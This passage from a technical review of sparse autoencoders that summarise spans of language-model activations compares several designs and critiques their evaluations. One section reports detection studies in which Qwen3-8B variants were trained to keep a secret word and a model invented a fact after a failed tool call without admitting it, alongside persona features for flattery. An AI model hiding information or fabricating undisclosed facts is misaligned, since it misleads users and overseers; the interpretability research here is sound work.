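| $a=1.5$ at every token | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
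| $a=2.4$ at 50 tokens, 0 at the other 50 | 1.4 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

In the first row, the average of $a$ is 0.03, far below the threshold of 1, so averaging first erases the event. In the last row, an intermittent signal also loses strength. Under this rule, the code of the average can never exceed the mean of the codes, so averaging first seems like a bad idea.

Its advantage comes from the competition between features in a TopK SAE. The encoder's weighted sums are linear, so

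$$W_{\text{enc}}\bar x+b_{\text{enc}}=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(W_{\text{enc}}x_t+b_{\text{enc}}\right),$$

where $\bar x$ is the average activation. With the same encoder, the two orders therefore differ only in when the selection happens. In the bee passage, the topic feature's strengths before selection average 3.3 over the six listed tokens. A feature for the word "they" might have a strength of 6 at that word and zero at the other five tokens, for an average of 1.0. Features of this kind beat the topic at three of the six tokens, but they lose to it once the activations are averaged.

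Der and colleagues compare averaging to a low-pass filter, which preserves what changes slowly along the text and weakens what changes quickly. If the token-specific part of a signal varied independently from token to token, averaging over $T$ tokens would shrink its typical size by a factor of $\sqrt{T}$, or 10 for 100 tokens. An event at a single token shrinks by a factor of $T$, or 100. An event of size 3 against background variation of size 1 would therefore become 0.03 against 0.1, so lowering the threshold would not reliably recover it.

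Like the Temporal SAE's loss, the filter can't separate meaning from form, because a text's language and layout last as long as its subject does.

### Brief and lasting signals in practice

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) measured this dilution with a natural language autoencoder, which uses two models instead of a sparse dictionary. One model describes an activation in words, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description. They gave the autoencoder averages of Qwen3-8B's activations over windows of increasing width.

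One test used versions of Qwen3-8B that other researchers had trained to keep a secret word. Descriptions from the start of the assistant's turn mentioned the word far more often than descriptions from anywhere else, and recovery fell steadily as the window widened. Another test used cases where Qwen3-8B had to look up a fact with a broken tool and invented the fact without admitting it. A description from any token in the invented passage was about equally likely to reveal the invention. Widening the window improved detection until the window extended past that passage, after which detection fell. The fabrication results varied a great deal between training runs, but both curves have the shapes expected from the arithmetic.

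Some of the loss came from the reader's lack of training on averages. Bazzani and Mossing trained another version in which a quarter of the examples were averages over 4, 16, 64 or 256 tokens, and it recovered the secret word more often than the original at wide windows. They also scaled each activation to length one before averaging, which keeps tokens with longer activation vectors from having more influence on the mean.

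A weighted average can preserve a brief event if the weights favour the moments when it occurs. *From Black Box to Biomarker* (2025) uses this approach in speech models that detect Parkinson's disease. The detection model first learns how much attention to give each short frame of a recording, and an SAE with only 64 features then encodes the weighted average. Replacing that average with the SAE's reconstruction lowered the F1 score by less than two percentage points. However, the model learns the weights from recordings with known diagnoses, so the dictionary can describe only the information that remains after weighting for that task.

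### Turn-averaged SAEs

Der and colleagues average the activations in each conversation turn with equal weights and train a BatchTopK SAE to reconstruct the average, $\bar x$. The average has as many dimensions as a single activation, so the architecture and training code stay the same.

The main experiments use layer 19 of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, about 70% of the way through the model, with 32,768 features and $k=128$. The training text is the assistant's side of LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large collection of real conversations with chatbots. One pass over this text yields 1.58 million averages, compared with 266 million activations for a per-token SAE, so the average turn has about 168 tokens. The data set dates from 2023, before Qwen-2.5 existed, so other models wrote the replies. Qwen is therefore a reader model, and a feature for mistaken answers shows how it represents another model's mistake.

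An average can't restore the detail of individual tokens, so the researchers tried two ways of keeping both. The decoupled design splits each activation into the turn's average and a remainder,

$$x_t=\bar x+(x_t-\bar x),$$

and trains a separate SAE on each part with $k=64$. Adding the two outputs reconstructs the token, with the same turn-level contribution at every position. The two dictionaries share no parameters and each has half the budget. Nor can researchers trace an effect from the turn-level features to the token-level ones, because adding the same vector to every token leaves $x_t-\bar x$ unchanged.

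The nested design keeps a single dictionary and changes the loss to

$$\sum_t\left\|x_t-\hat x_t\right\|_2^2+\alpha\left\|\bar x-\hat{\bar x}^{(1:h)}\right\|_2^2 .$$

The full dictionary reconstructs each token, and the first $h$ features (the inner block) must also reconstruct the average on their own. This follows the nested dictionaries described at the start, except that the inner block has a different target from the full dictionary. The researchers tried values of $\alpha$ from 0.25 to 4 and settled on 1, with half the features in the inner block.

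| SAE | Error on turn averages | Error on single tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Turn-averaged | 0.097 | 1.799 |
| Per-token | 0.355 | 0.162 |
| Nested, 16,384 inner features | 0.116 | 0.167 |
| Nested, 8,192 inner features | 0.120 | 0.169 |
| Decoupled | 0.128 | 0.212 |

The errors are mean squared errors divided by the average squared length of the activations (nMSE), so an SAE that always returned a zero vector would score 1. The turn-averaged SAE scores far above 1 on single tokens. On averages, the per-token SAE has more than three times the turn-averaged SAE's error, because an average is unlike anything in its training data. Researchers who want to encode averages therefore need to train on them. The nested SAE comes close to the per-token SAE on single tokens and to the turn-averaged SAE on averages. The decoupled SAE is worse than the nested one on both.

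The numbers in the two columns aren't comparable. Averages of turns should vary less around the overall mean than single tokens do, and the decoder's bias can supply that mean without using any features. As an invented example, suppose the squared length of the mean is 50, and the variance around it is 50 for tokens and 10 for turn averages. An error of 0.162 on tokens would then leave 32% of their variance unexplained, while an error of 0.097 on averages would leave 58%. The lower error on averages therefore doesn't establish that they are easier to reconstruct.

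SAEs trained only on assistant turns had 1.5 to 3 times as much error on user turns as on assistant turns at the four layers tested. At layer 21, the error was 0.088 on assistant turns and 0.272 on user turns. Training on both lowered the user error to 0.101 and left the assistant error unchanged.

### What the features say about a reply

In one example from Der and colleagues, a reply reads "The highest number below 100 that does not contain the digit 9 is 95." The correct answer is 88. Labels for the active turn-averaged features include "Incorrect answers to digit-exclusion number puzzles" and "Confidently stating incorrect mathematical and numerical facts". The nested SAE's features also refer to a mistake, but the per-token SAE's features cover digits and numerical reasoning without referring to one.

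The published examples don't show whether the features track incorrectness, which would be an impressive result. Those for the digit-puzzle feature are other digit puzzles that a chatbot got wrong, such as one where it answered 99 when asked for the highest number without a 9. If chatbots nearly always fail at these puzzles, a feature for the puzzle itself would get the same label. The other feature is more promising because its examples include the claim that 119 is the largest prime below 100, but that is also a short answer about a number. A simple test would be to replace 95 with 88 and check whether the features switch off.

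For a 351-token outline of an article on car safety, the turn-averaged features represented Roman-numeral headings, automotive advice and regulatory standards. One or more per-token features represented the outline structure, but the others represented broad business vocabulary and the word "design". The researchers hand-picked examples like this from 316,000 held-out turns because the contrast was clear.

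They also looked for features linked to particular personas. They prompted Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct to be evil, to invent facts or to flatter, then prompted it to do the opposite, and ranked features by the ratio of their average strengths in the two sets of replies. Qwen wrote these replies, so here the activations come from the model that produced the text. For flattery, the top turn-averaged features included ones for compliments, enthusiastic agreement and motivational messages, but the one with the highest ratio was "Friendly farewell and closing pleasantries from assistant". For invented facts, the top feature was "Assistant declining to make predictions about uncertain future events", which sounds like the opposite behaviour.

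These rankings don't separate a warm tone from agreement with a user who is wrong. Such agreement is the harmful part of flattery, and a warm tone can occur without it. The per-token SAE also produced a mix of relevant and puzzling features, and Der and colleagues don't claim that either kind of dictionary is better at finding personas.

### Complete descriptions and recognisable ones

For a broader comparison, the researchers sampled 2,000 held-out turns and described each with features from the turn-averaged, per-token and nested SAEs. They pooled the per-token and nested codes once by sum and once by maximum, which gave five descriptions per turn. Versions of Anthropic's Claude judged the descriptions.

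In the matching test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 received one description and ten texts, and had to choose the text that matched the description. For the other tests, Sonnet summarized each turn in 24 fields, covering things like topic, structure, tone, persona and intent. It then chose which of two descriptions covered the summary more completely, and separately ranked all five descriptions. The last measure uses a text embedding model instead of a judge to compare feature labels with the summary fields.

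| Description | Correct text chosen from ten | Pairwise wins for completeness | Average rank of five | Similarity to summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn-averaged | 73.9% | 87.9% | 2.03 | 0.663 |
| Per-token, maximum | 95.0% | 67.0% | 2.47 | 0.617 |
| Per-token, sum | 87.0% | 60.2% | 2.36 | 0.647 |
| Nested, sum | 70.6% | 31.5% | 3.36 | 0.658 |
| Nested, maximum | 57.3% | 3.4% | 4.79 | 0.640 |

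The per-token features pooled by maximum are best for recognising a text, while the turn-averaged features are best for describing it fully. Taking the maximum brings out rare details, such as an unusual name, one of which is often enough to identify a text. Averaging over a turn loses much of that detail. Given the labels of the turn-averaged features, the judge failed to pick the right text more than a quarter of the time, even though the nine alternatives were chosen at random.

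The turn-averaged SAE's 87.9% win rate is an average over four opponents, including the very weak nested SAE pooled by maximum. Against the per-token SAE pooled by maximum, it won 79.7% of the time. The nested SAE's poor scores are harder to explain because its reconstruction error was low. When the researchers summed its token codes, about 99% of the top 128 features came from the inner block, so the description resembled one from a turn-averaged SAE with half the dictionary.

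The completeness tests favor turn-averaged features in two ways. First, Sonnet was told not to quote or paraphrase the turn, so its summary leaves out the specific details that per-token features capture. Second, only the labelling prompts for the per-token and nested SAEs highlight individual tokens, which encourages labels about words. Der and colleagues acknowledge this second problem.

The result also depends on the judge's prompt. Evaluators often write the opening of the judge's answer in advance so that the rest follows a fixed format. With a prewritten opening, Sonnet preferred the turn-averaged features 49.1% of the time, which the researchers treat as chance, compared with 83.1% without one. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, preferred them more often with the opening (82.7%) than without it (62.7%).

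The researchers reject the first configuration as unreliable and use Sonnet without a prepared opening for their main results. This is reasonable because the other three configurations and the embedding measure all favour turn-averaged features. But the size of the advantage is uncertain, and the difference in embedding similarity is modest (0.663 against 0.647). The combined scores also don't show how the features did on individual fields. The intent field records only the apparent purpose of a reply, such as telling the reader how apples and oranges differ, not any hidden aim.

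### Spans of 24,000 to 32,000 tokens

The method doesn't limit the length of a span. Der and colleagues used the SAE trained on chat turns to encode the average activations of whole documents from LongBench v2, a benchmark for long texts. The documents had between 24,000 and 32,000 tokens, roughly 150 times the length of a typical training turn.

For an investment report of 26,920 tokens, the strongest turn-averaged features covered stock advice, market strategy, company earnings and macroeconomics. The summed per-token features missed macroeconomics. For a 30,023-token paper on drawing grass in computer graphics, the turn-averaged features identified computer graphics and academic writing, while the per-token features missed computer graphics. The turn-averaged list also included "Video game mechanics, tips, and lore explanations", which fits the paper's vocabulary better than its content.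 Many labels still describe a chatbot's replies because the dictionary was trained on chat data.

These two documents were chosen from a pool of about 50, so they show that the method can work at this length, but not how often it does. All the features listed concern subject or genre. A 100-token passage makes up less than 0.4% of the tokens averaged for the investment report, so a single contradiction or hidden instruction would be unlikely to appear in the code.

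### Chunks of ordinary text

The comparison in *Beyond Token Scale* controls more of the conditions. Its researchers cut documents from the Pile into chunks of 32, 64, 128, 256 or 512 tokens and ran each chunk through Qwen3.5-9B-Base separately, so no chunk's activations contain context from the text before it. Their simplest design, Mean-Chunk, encodes a chunk's average activation and reconstructs that same average:

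$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mean}}=\mathbb{E}_A\left\|\mu_A-\hat\mu_A\right\|_2^2+\lambda_{\text{aux}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}},$$

where $\mu_A$ is the average over chunk $A$ and the second term revives inactive features. Each chunk counts equally, whatever its length. The short chunks therefore have a large say in training, and their averages keep more of the wording.

The researchers trained Mean-Chunk, a BatchTopK SAE and a Temporal SAE on the same billion tokens at layer 21, each with 65,536 features and $k=128$. That text gives a per-token SAE a billion inputs but Mean-Chunk only about five million, because each input is the average of a chunk. Mean-Chunk still explained 93.8% of the variance of the averages around their overall mean. This figure is more informative than the nMSE for turn averages because its denominator excludes the part that is the same in every average.

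To test what the features represent, the researchers drew 1,000 at random from each dictionary. For each feature, they gave a language model ten held-out texts that strongly activated it, without identifying the SAE it came from. A feature counted as high-level if one semantic or functional concept fitted at least six of the ten texts and no surface rule, such as a fixed phrase or a punctuation pattern, could explain the examples. Of the features sampled from Mean-Chunk, 34.8% were high-level, compared with 17.2% for BatchTopK and 16.8% for the Temporal SAE.

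Chance can't explain such a gap with samples of this size. But the judge didn't see activation values, so it couldn't tell where in a text a per-token feature was active. A feature for the exact point where a writer retracts a claim could fail because the ten passages seem to have nothing in common. The test measures how visible a feature's meaning is in a whole passage. This is useful for someone who reads passages, but it favours dictionaries trained on them. Nearly two thirds of Mean-Chunk's features failed too. A feature for a specific subject can pass as easily as one for a kind of argument, so the census isn't a count of reasoning features.

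In a separate test of how well labels predict activation, the researchers used the same labelling prompt for every SAE, which avoids the difference in prompts that complicates the turn-averaged results. The prompt asks for a pattern across a complete 128-token text and forbids looking for a trigger word. This instruction rules out the correct label for a per-token feature that responds to one word.

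The same paper compares the two orders of operation more directly. The researchers encoded 2,048 scientific papers from eight fields. For the per-token SAEs, they encoded each token and then averaged the codes. For Mean-Chunk, they averaged the activations before encoding them. Among the ten papers with the codes most similar to a given paper's, the share from the same field was 66.6% for Mean-Chunk, 66.7% for BatchTopK and 67.8% for the Temporal SAE. When the researchers assigned later papers to a field by a vote of their ten nearest earlier papers, Mean-Chunk was right 73.6% of the time and the other two about 74.5%.

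Averaging activations before encoding made individual features look more meaningful but didn't make the codes as a whole any better at grouping papers by subject. In practical tests, Mean-Chunk's clearest advantages are in steering and in recognising backtracking when the usual cue words are absent. Pooling the codes of an existing per-token SAE may be enough for sorting documents by topic.

Mean-Chunk's objective still rewards reconstructing any information about wording or layout that remains in the average. Its designers cite this as a reason to change the reconstruction target as well as the input.

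### Dictionaries trained on text embeddings

A related approach replaces the average with a separate model's embedding of the passage. Versions of this idea predate the current work on language models' activations. *Learning and Evaluating Sparse Interpretable Sentence Embeddings* (2018) trained a small network to compress each sentence into 500 numbers, then rewrote those vectors as sparse combinations of entries from a dictionary of 2,000.

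*Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) trains one TopK SAE on OpenAI embeddings of 272,000 astrophysics abstracts and another on embeddings of 153,000 computer science abstracts. *Decoding Dense Embeddings* (2025) applies the method to embeddings made for document search, to explain search results. The SAE in *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) is a standard TopK SAE, except that its encoder and decoder share weights.

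Dictionaries trained on an embedding model's vectors need only the text, as a reader model's features do, and storing one vector per passage takes little space. An embedding model may also combine a passage's tokens in more complex ways than averaging. But it learns to do so for a particular task, often search or comparison, and the vector may omit details that don't help with that task.

In *What Makes Good Multilingual Reasoning?*, Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2026) applied the approach to reasoning traces that four models wrote for mathematics problems in ten languages. They cut each trace into chunks of up to 400 words, embedded the chunks with LaBSE, a multilingual embedding model, and trained a BatchTopK SAE on the embeddings for each model and language. They labeled each chunk correct or incorrect to match its whole trace. They then kept the 20 features that correlated most strongly with this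 label and asked GPT-4o to name each feature from ten chunks that activated it and ten that didn't.

The named concepts are easy to understand, and some are associated with large differences in accuracy. On the easier of two benchmarks, German traces that repeated a phrase or step verbatim were correct 82 percentage points less often than those that didn't, and Thai traces that mixed languages were correct 36 points less often. On the harder benchmark, which uses competition problems, Spanish traces that frequently used "Wait" to signal reconsideration were correct 17 points less often, while English traces that repeatedly re-evaluated earlier steps were correct 14 points more often.

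Some of these comparisons depend on very few examples. The English re-evaluation concept, for instance, was present in 99% of examples, so almost none lacked it. A correct chunk also counts as incorrect if its trace fails later. The differences are correlations, so a hard problem could cause both the repeated phrases and the wrong answer.

Several of the concepts describe wording, such as "Wait" or ordinal adverbs like "first" and "next". Others have names that suggest reasoning, such as a series of logical deductions to verify earlier calculations, but the evidence for them also comes only from the text, because the SAE had no access to what the four models computed while writing it. Ki and colleagues found that on the easier benchmark, none of their 16 hand-designed measures of a trace strongly predicted accuracy in English. They suggest that the models often solve these problems internally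 and write out the reasoning mainly to present the answer. If that is right, a dictionary trained on the traces can describe how the models present a solution but not how they found it.

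## Training a span's features to predict a step or a neighbouring passage

An SAE given a longer input can still copy its wording and layout, so two methods from 2026 also change what the code has to predict. Cross-Chunk encodes one passage and predicts the average activation of the neighbouring passage, which favours information the two share. The Step-level SAE encodes one reasoning step and regenerates its text given the earlier steps, which favours information the step adds. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) applies a related idea across layers instead of across text, training each layer's features to predict the next layer's and tying the last layer's to the model's output.

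### Predicting the next passage

Cross-Chunk comes from *Beyond Token Scale* and uses the same model, text, dictionary size and sparsity budget as Mean-Chunk, which reconstructs a chunk's own average. Let $A$ and $B$ be adjacent chunks of one document with average activations $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$, and let $\hat y(\mu)$ be the decoder's output when the encoder receives $\mu$. Leaving out a fixed rescaling of the activations, the loss is

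$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cross}}=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{A,B}\Big[\|\hat y(\mu_A)-\mu_B\|_2^2+\|\hat y(\mu_B)-\mu_A\|_2^2\Big]+\lambda_{\text{aux}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}} .$$

In an invented example, each chunk's average contains 2 units of a topic direction shared by both chunks and 3 units of a detail direction found only in that chunk. The directions are all perpendicular to one another and have length one, and the code for $A$ can use only one feature.

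| Feature kept from A | Error when reconstructing A | Error when predicting B |
|---|---|---|
| A's detail | 4 | 22 |
| Topic | 9 | 9 |
| None | 13 | 13 |

The detail is the better choice for reconstructing $A$, because it is the larger part, but it makes the prediction of $B$ worse than using neither feature. Decoder directions have a fixed length, so training can't shrink the detail's direction, but it can lower the feature's strength. BatchTopK keeps only the largest strengths, so the topic can then take the detail's place in the code. *VJEPA* (2026) describes the same principle in a family of models that predict representations of missing data, where prediction keeps structure that carries over and drops detail that is hard or unnecessary to predict.

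Neighbouring passages, however, usually share a language and genre as well as a topic, and they often repeat the same names and technical terms. Features for all of these lower the loss, so Cross-Chunk discourages only features for wording that changes from one chunk to the next. It also doesn't reward representing an event that isn't reflected in the neighbouring chunk.

The method also ignores order. It uses the same encoder and decoder to predict earlier and later passages, and the decoder has no information about which one is its target. Its best prediction is therefore a blend of what tends to come before and after such a passage. For example, a feature for passages that pose a question could not specifically predict an answer.

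The researchers run the language model on each chunk separately and restart the position count. If the model processed $A$ and then $B$ in one pass, attention would carry information about $A$ into the activations of $B$. The encoder could then use that information to predict $A$, even if the two passages had little in common. Separate processing prevents this but removes some context. A pronoun at the start of $B$ may have nothing to refer to, and the features describe how the model represents the passage in isolation, which may differ from how it represents the passage within the document.

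### Combining the two targets

Joint-Chunk encodes $A$ once and uses the code for both tasks. All 65,536 features help to reconstruct $A$, but only the first 32,768 can help to predict $B$. For this pair the reconstruction loss is

$$\frac{1}{1+\alpha}\left[\frac{\|\hat y_{\text{self}}(\mu_A)-\mu_A\|_2^2}{b_{\text{self}}}+\alpha\,\frac{\|\hat y_{\text{partner}}(\mu_A)-\mu_B\|_2^2}{b_{\text{partner}}}\right],$$

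where each $b$ is the error from always predicting the mean of that target. Dividing by it prevents the harder task from dominating. The main experiments use $\alpha=0.25$, which gives reconstruction 80% of the weight. As in the nested design of Der and colleagues, the first block has a target of its own, but here that target lies outside the text that the encoder receives. The first block can still hold details specific to $A$, because it also contributes to reconstructing $A$.

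Raising $\alpha$ from 0.25 to 1.5 lowered the FVE for the chunk's own average from 0.926 to 0.897. It didn't improve the prediction of the neighbour, whose FVE fell from 0.670 to 0.662. The researchers also trained a dense network, with no sparsity limit, to predict the neighbour, and it reached only 0.677. The first block of Joint-Chunk therefore captures nearly everything that the dense network could predict, though a stronger network might predict more.

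For neighbour prediction, *Beyond Token Scale* calculates an SAE's fidelity score by dividing its FVE by the dense network's. An SAE with an FVE of 0.67 therefore scores 99%, even though it leaves a third of the variance unexplained.

### Finding passages from the same document

The retrieval test uses each SAE to rank 749 candidate chunks by the cosine similarity of their codes to the code of a query chunk. The correct candidate comes from the same document as the query, while the other 748 come from different documents and have the same length as the correct one. The query and the correct chunk share few words. The number of distinct words found in both, divided by the number found in either, is at most 0.1. A result counts as correct if the right chunk ranks in the top five, which would happen 0.7% of the time by random guessing.

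Cross-Chunk succeeded for 77.0% of queries, compared with 64.1% for the Temporal SAE, the best per-token design. Mean-Chunk also beat the per-token SAEs but scored well below Cross-Chunk, so both the longer input and the new target seem to help. In one example about volcanic activity, the two chunks shared no content words.

Most pairs probably aren't that extreme. Two chunks with 100 distinct words each can share 18 and stay under the limit, and those 18 may include a name or a technical term. The competing chunks also come from other documents in the Pile, which mixes many kinds of text, so they can often be ruled out by language, genre or broad subject. Choosing competitors on the same subject would make the test harder.

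The task also closely resembles Cross-Chunk's training. Developers of search systems have long used pairs of texts from the same document to train models to match related texts. *Unsupervised Dense Information Retrieval with Contrastive Learning* (2021) used two random spans of a document as a matching pair, and *AugTriever* (2022) lists neighbouring pieces of text as one way to build such pairs. An SAE trained to predict neighbouring passages should therefore do well at finding text from the same document. The result shows that the training worked and carried over to unseen documents, but it is weaker evidence about whether the features are better for other purposes.

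### Persistence, dictionary use and later papers

*Beyond Token Scale* also measures persistence lift, which is how often a feature is active in both of two adjacent chunks minus how often it is active in both of two chunks from different documents. Cross-Chunk had the highest average persistence lift. This measure differs from the persistence that Luo and colleagues measured, which follows the signal along a feature's direction from token to token.

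The subtraction removes coincidences, but the score still depends on how common a feature is. If a feature is active in a share $p$ of chunks and always covers whole documents, it is active in both of two adjacent chunks with probability $p$ and in both of two shuffled chunks with probability $p^2$. Its score is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 for a feature active in half of all chunks and about 0.01 for one active in 1% of them, although both persist perfectly. A dictionary whose features are more common can therefore score higher even if they are no more persistent.

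A second measure is how evenly the dictionary's total activity is spread over the features that are ever active. It is 100% if they all have the same total, and it drops as a few features come to dominate. Cross-Chunk scored 32.5%, the same as if about a third of those features shared the activity equally. That was more than five times the BatchTopK SAE's score. An even spread suggests that the dictionary isn't wasting much of its capacity, but features for arbitrary document IDs would also produce one.

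The classification tests are better evidence that the codes are useful for more than matching neighbours. In these tests, a logistic regression was trained to predict a scientific paper's field from its code. On held-out papers first submitted in 2023 or later, Cross-Chunk had the highest accuracy of the SAEs, at 82.9%. It also ranked first among them when the classifier was trained on between 1 and 256 labelled papers per field.

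Cross-Chunk also scored highest on the nearest-neighbour tests described in the previous section. Of each paper's ten nearest neighbours, 70.6% were from the same field, compared with 67.8% for the next best design, the Temporal SAE. A vote of the ten nearest earlier papers identified a later paper's field correctly 77.4% of the time, compared with 74.5% for BatchTopK. Mean-Chunk had no such lead, so the improvement on these tests seems to come from the prediction target, with little from averaging.

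The improvement varies by field. The share of neighbours from the same field rose by 9.7 percentage points for quantitative biology and 3.9 for quantitative finance, but the per-token SAEs did better on economics and mathematics. The classifier was not trained on the later papers, but Qwen3.5-9B-Base, a 2026 model, may have been. The comparison also includes only SAEs. Given the results of Kantamneni and colleagues, showing that Cross-Chunk is useful in practice as a classifier would also require comparing it with a strong probe on raw activations.

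All of this evidence comes from layer 21 of one model, in a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. The researchers devised several of the measures themselves, including the adjusted fidelity score and persistence lift. The confidence intervals account for the choice of test examples and features, but not for how much the comparisons would change if the dictionaries were retrained.

### Compressing one step of reasoning

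Cross-Chunk would probably discard much of what makes a single step of reasoning distinctive. The method in *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, ICML 2026) is designed to keep that information. It splits worked solutions into steps at punctuation or line breaks. Let $s_k$ be the current step and $C_k$ the problem and the steps before it.

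The encoder is a small language model that starts from the weights of either Qwen2.5-0.5B or Llama-3.2-1B. It reads $C_k$, a separator and $s_k$, and its last activation $h_k$ becomes the code

$$z_k=\mathrm{ReLU}(Wh_k+b).$$

The decoder is a second language model with the same starting weights. It receives $C_k$ as text, with the code appended as one extra vector, and writes the step one token at a time. If the step has $L$ tokens $t_1,\dots,t_L$, the loss is

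$$-\frac1L\sum_{i=1}^{L}\log P\left(t_i\mid C_k,z_k,t_{<i}\right)+\lambda\|z_k\|_1 .$$

The first term is low when the decoder gives the step's actual tokens a high probability. During training, a controller raises or lowers $\lambda$ by 1% at a time to bring the average sum of feature strengths to a target of 10. Small random noise added to each feature limits how much information the code can carry.

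The decoder already has the context, so repeating it in the code uses up strength without helping. The code should hold information that the decoder couldn't have guessed. Suppose the decoder gives "7" a probability of 0.98 after "3 + 4 =". Storing the 7 would lower that token's loss by at most 0.02. If the decoder gives the step's opening word a probability of 0.1, storing that word could lower the loss by 2.3. If the step contains the wrong answer "8", and the decoder gave it a probability of 0.001, storing the 8 could lower the loss by 6.9.

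The code should therefore record mistakes and unexpected turns, but also arbitrary choices of wording. It needs almost no space for an essential calculation with an obvious result. "What a step adds" means what the decoder would predict poorly without the code, which can differ from what matters to the argument.

The code is also much less sparse than those of the other SAEs in this report. It has only as many features as $h_k$ has dimensions, which is 896 in the Qwen version. On average, about 260 of these (29%) are active, whereas Cross-Chunk uses 128 out of 65,536. In the Llama version, 16% are active. If the strengths in the Qwen version add up to the target of 10, the average active feature has a strength of about 0.04, only four times the typical size of the noise.

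Stricter sparsity made these features harder to describe. Yang and colleagues used Neuron to Graph, a tool that searches for text patterns predicting when a feature is active. On school mathematics problems, the patterns had an F1 score of 79% with a sparsity target of 10, but 53% with a target of 3. The researchers suggest that a lower target forces unrelated ideas into the same feature.

### What the code predicts about a step

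To see what the codes contain, Yang and colleagues trained small neural networks to predict four properties of a step: whether it is correct, whether it follows logically from the context, its length in tokens, and its first token. They used two sets of mathematics problems, the school-level GSM8K and the harder MATH-500. The constant guess in the first row of the table uses no features.

| Input | Correct, GSM8K | Correct, MATH-500 | Logical, MATH-500 | Length error, GSM8K | First-token perplexity, GSM8K |
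|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant guess | 70.5% | 70.7% | 55.1% | 28.0 | 61.0 |
| Per-token SAE, last token | 72.4% | 86.8% | 60.6% | 29.1 | 103.5 |
| Per-token SAE, all tokens | 74.4% | 86.9% | 67.4% | 25.8 | 61.6 |
| Step-level SAE, Qwen | 78.6% | 82.7% | 76.6% | 2.1 | 4.1 |
| Step-level SAE, Llama | 80.6% | 86.2% | 71.9% | 2.0 | 2.7 |

Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens left to choose from after the prediction, so lower is better. The Step-level SAE's advantage is by far the largest on length and first token. We would expect this from its loss, because the decoder needs both to regenerate the step and can't get them reliably from the context.

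The results are closer for predicting correctness. On GSM8K, the Llama version of the Step-level SAE beats the constant guess by 10 points and the better per-token baseline by 6. On MATH-500, both per-token baselines do slightly better than either Step-level SAE. The labels there come from GPT-4o-mini, which may make mistakes.

Yang and colleagues labelled the text that their decoder produced from each code. If they scored the per-token baselines against the same labels, the comparison favours the Step-level SAE, because its code helped to produce the labelled text. A language model fine-tuned to judge the original steps directly would be another useful baseline. It would show whether compressing a step into features helps, or whether any small model that reads the text can detect the same errors.

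They conclude that language models must partly know whether a step is correct before they write it. The experiment can't support this, because the encoder reads the finished step and can detect a wrong sum from the text itself. Testing for advance knowledge would require activations from the model that wrote the step, taken before it wrote the first token.

In the Qwen version, the probe predicted GSM8K step length with an error of 2.1 from the sparse code and 22.7 from $h_k$. But the encoder computes the code from $h_k$, so the code can't contain more information about the step than $h_k$ does. The sparse form makes the information easier for this probe to use, which is an advantage, but a smaller one than a reader might infer from the two errors.

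### Swapping and editing codes

To check that a code leaves out the background, the researchers decoded the code of one step with a different problem as context. Three language models then rated how independent the new text was of the original background, with 5 meaning completely independent. The averages ranged from 4.91 to 4.99.

These scores are strong evidence that little background leaks through, but they don't show that the code carries the content of the step. The judges are told to give even incoherent text a high score if it doesn't repeat the background. An empty code would also score highly, since the decoder would write something about the new problem. To test for the step's content, one could check whether the original operation, such as dividing a total by the number of people, reappears in the decoded text.

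Two case studies address this more directly. Changing features that were active in several solutions altered word choice and sentence structure. Exchanging the features unique to each of two solutions swapped their order of operations. If this held generally, the code would separate how a step is phrased from what it does, and a researcher could edit the approach while keeping the style, but two selected examples aren't enough to establish that. The edits also change what the trained decoder writes, not the model whose reasoning is under study.

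The correctness predictions can help choose a model's final answer. A common way to improve accuracy is to sample several solutions and take the most frequent answer. Yang and colleagues sampled 16 solutions and weighted each one's vote by its predicted correctness. On GSM8K, this raised accuracy from 46.2% to 46.8% for Qwen2.5-0.5B and from 16.6% to 19.4% for Llama-3.2-1B. The gains on two other sets of arithmetic problems were between 1.1 and 3.3 points.

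The method can score text from any model, but it helped larger ones less. With the Qwen version as judge, a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 80.2% to 80.8%, or three more problems out of 500. A 32-billion-parameter reasoning model's accuracy rose from 86.7% to 90.0% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, which is a gain of one problem. Neither model improved on the 2025 AIME.

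### Whose computation the code describes

Cross-Chunk's encoder receives activations from an unmodified language model, so its features depend on what that model represents. Each feature's decoder direction is what the feature contributes to a prediction about another passage, not a part of the current activation. The code can therefore leave out much of that activation without raising the loss.

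The Step-level SAE is further removed from any model under study. Training adjusts its encoder and decoder to compress steps, so they no longer compute what Qwen2.5-0.5B or Llama-3.2-1B would. Much of the training text also came from other sources, such as GPT-4, which generated the variations on GSM8K. The features describe regularities in written solutions as represented by a model trained for compression. Yang and colleagues found that patterns labelled as reasoning made up 40% of the features in the Llama version and 20% in the Qwen version, which they interpret as a difference between the two original models. It could equally reflect how each copy adapted to the compression task.

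Methods that work with steps can still use the model's original activations. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) trains SAEs on sentence activations from the reasoning model itself. Its dictionaries have only 5 to 50 features, a size meant to capture the main kinds of reasoning and exclude incidental wording. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025) trains a sparse encoder and a decoder together. The encoder turns a model's activations on the middle part of a text into sparse concepts, and the decoder uses these concepts to predict the text that follows. The decoder gets information from the activations only through the concepts.

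Even then, a capable decoder may supply the answer from its own knowledge. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) examined systems in which one language model describes another's activations. On some tasks, the descriptions gave no information beyond what the describing model could get from the input text alone. As a control, the paper proposes withholding the activations, supplying only the text, and checking whether performance drops. The Step-level SAE receives only text, so its results can't reveal anything about a model's internal reasoning that couldn't be learned from what the model wrote.

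## Whether span features detect reasoning or the words that mark it

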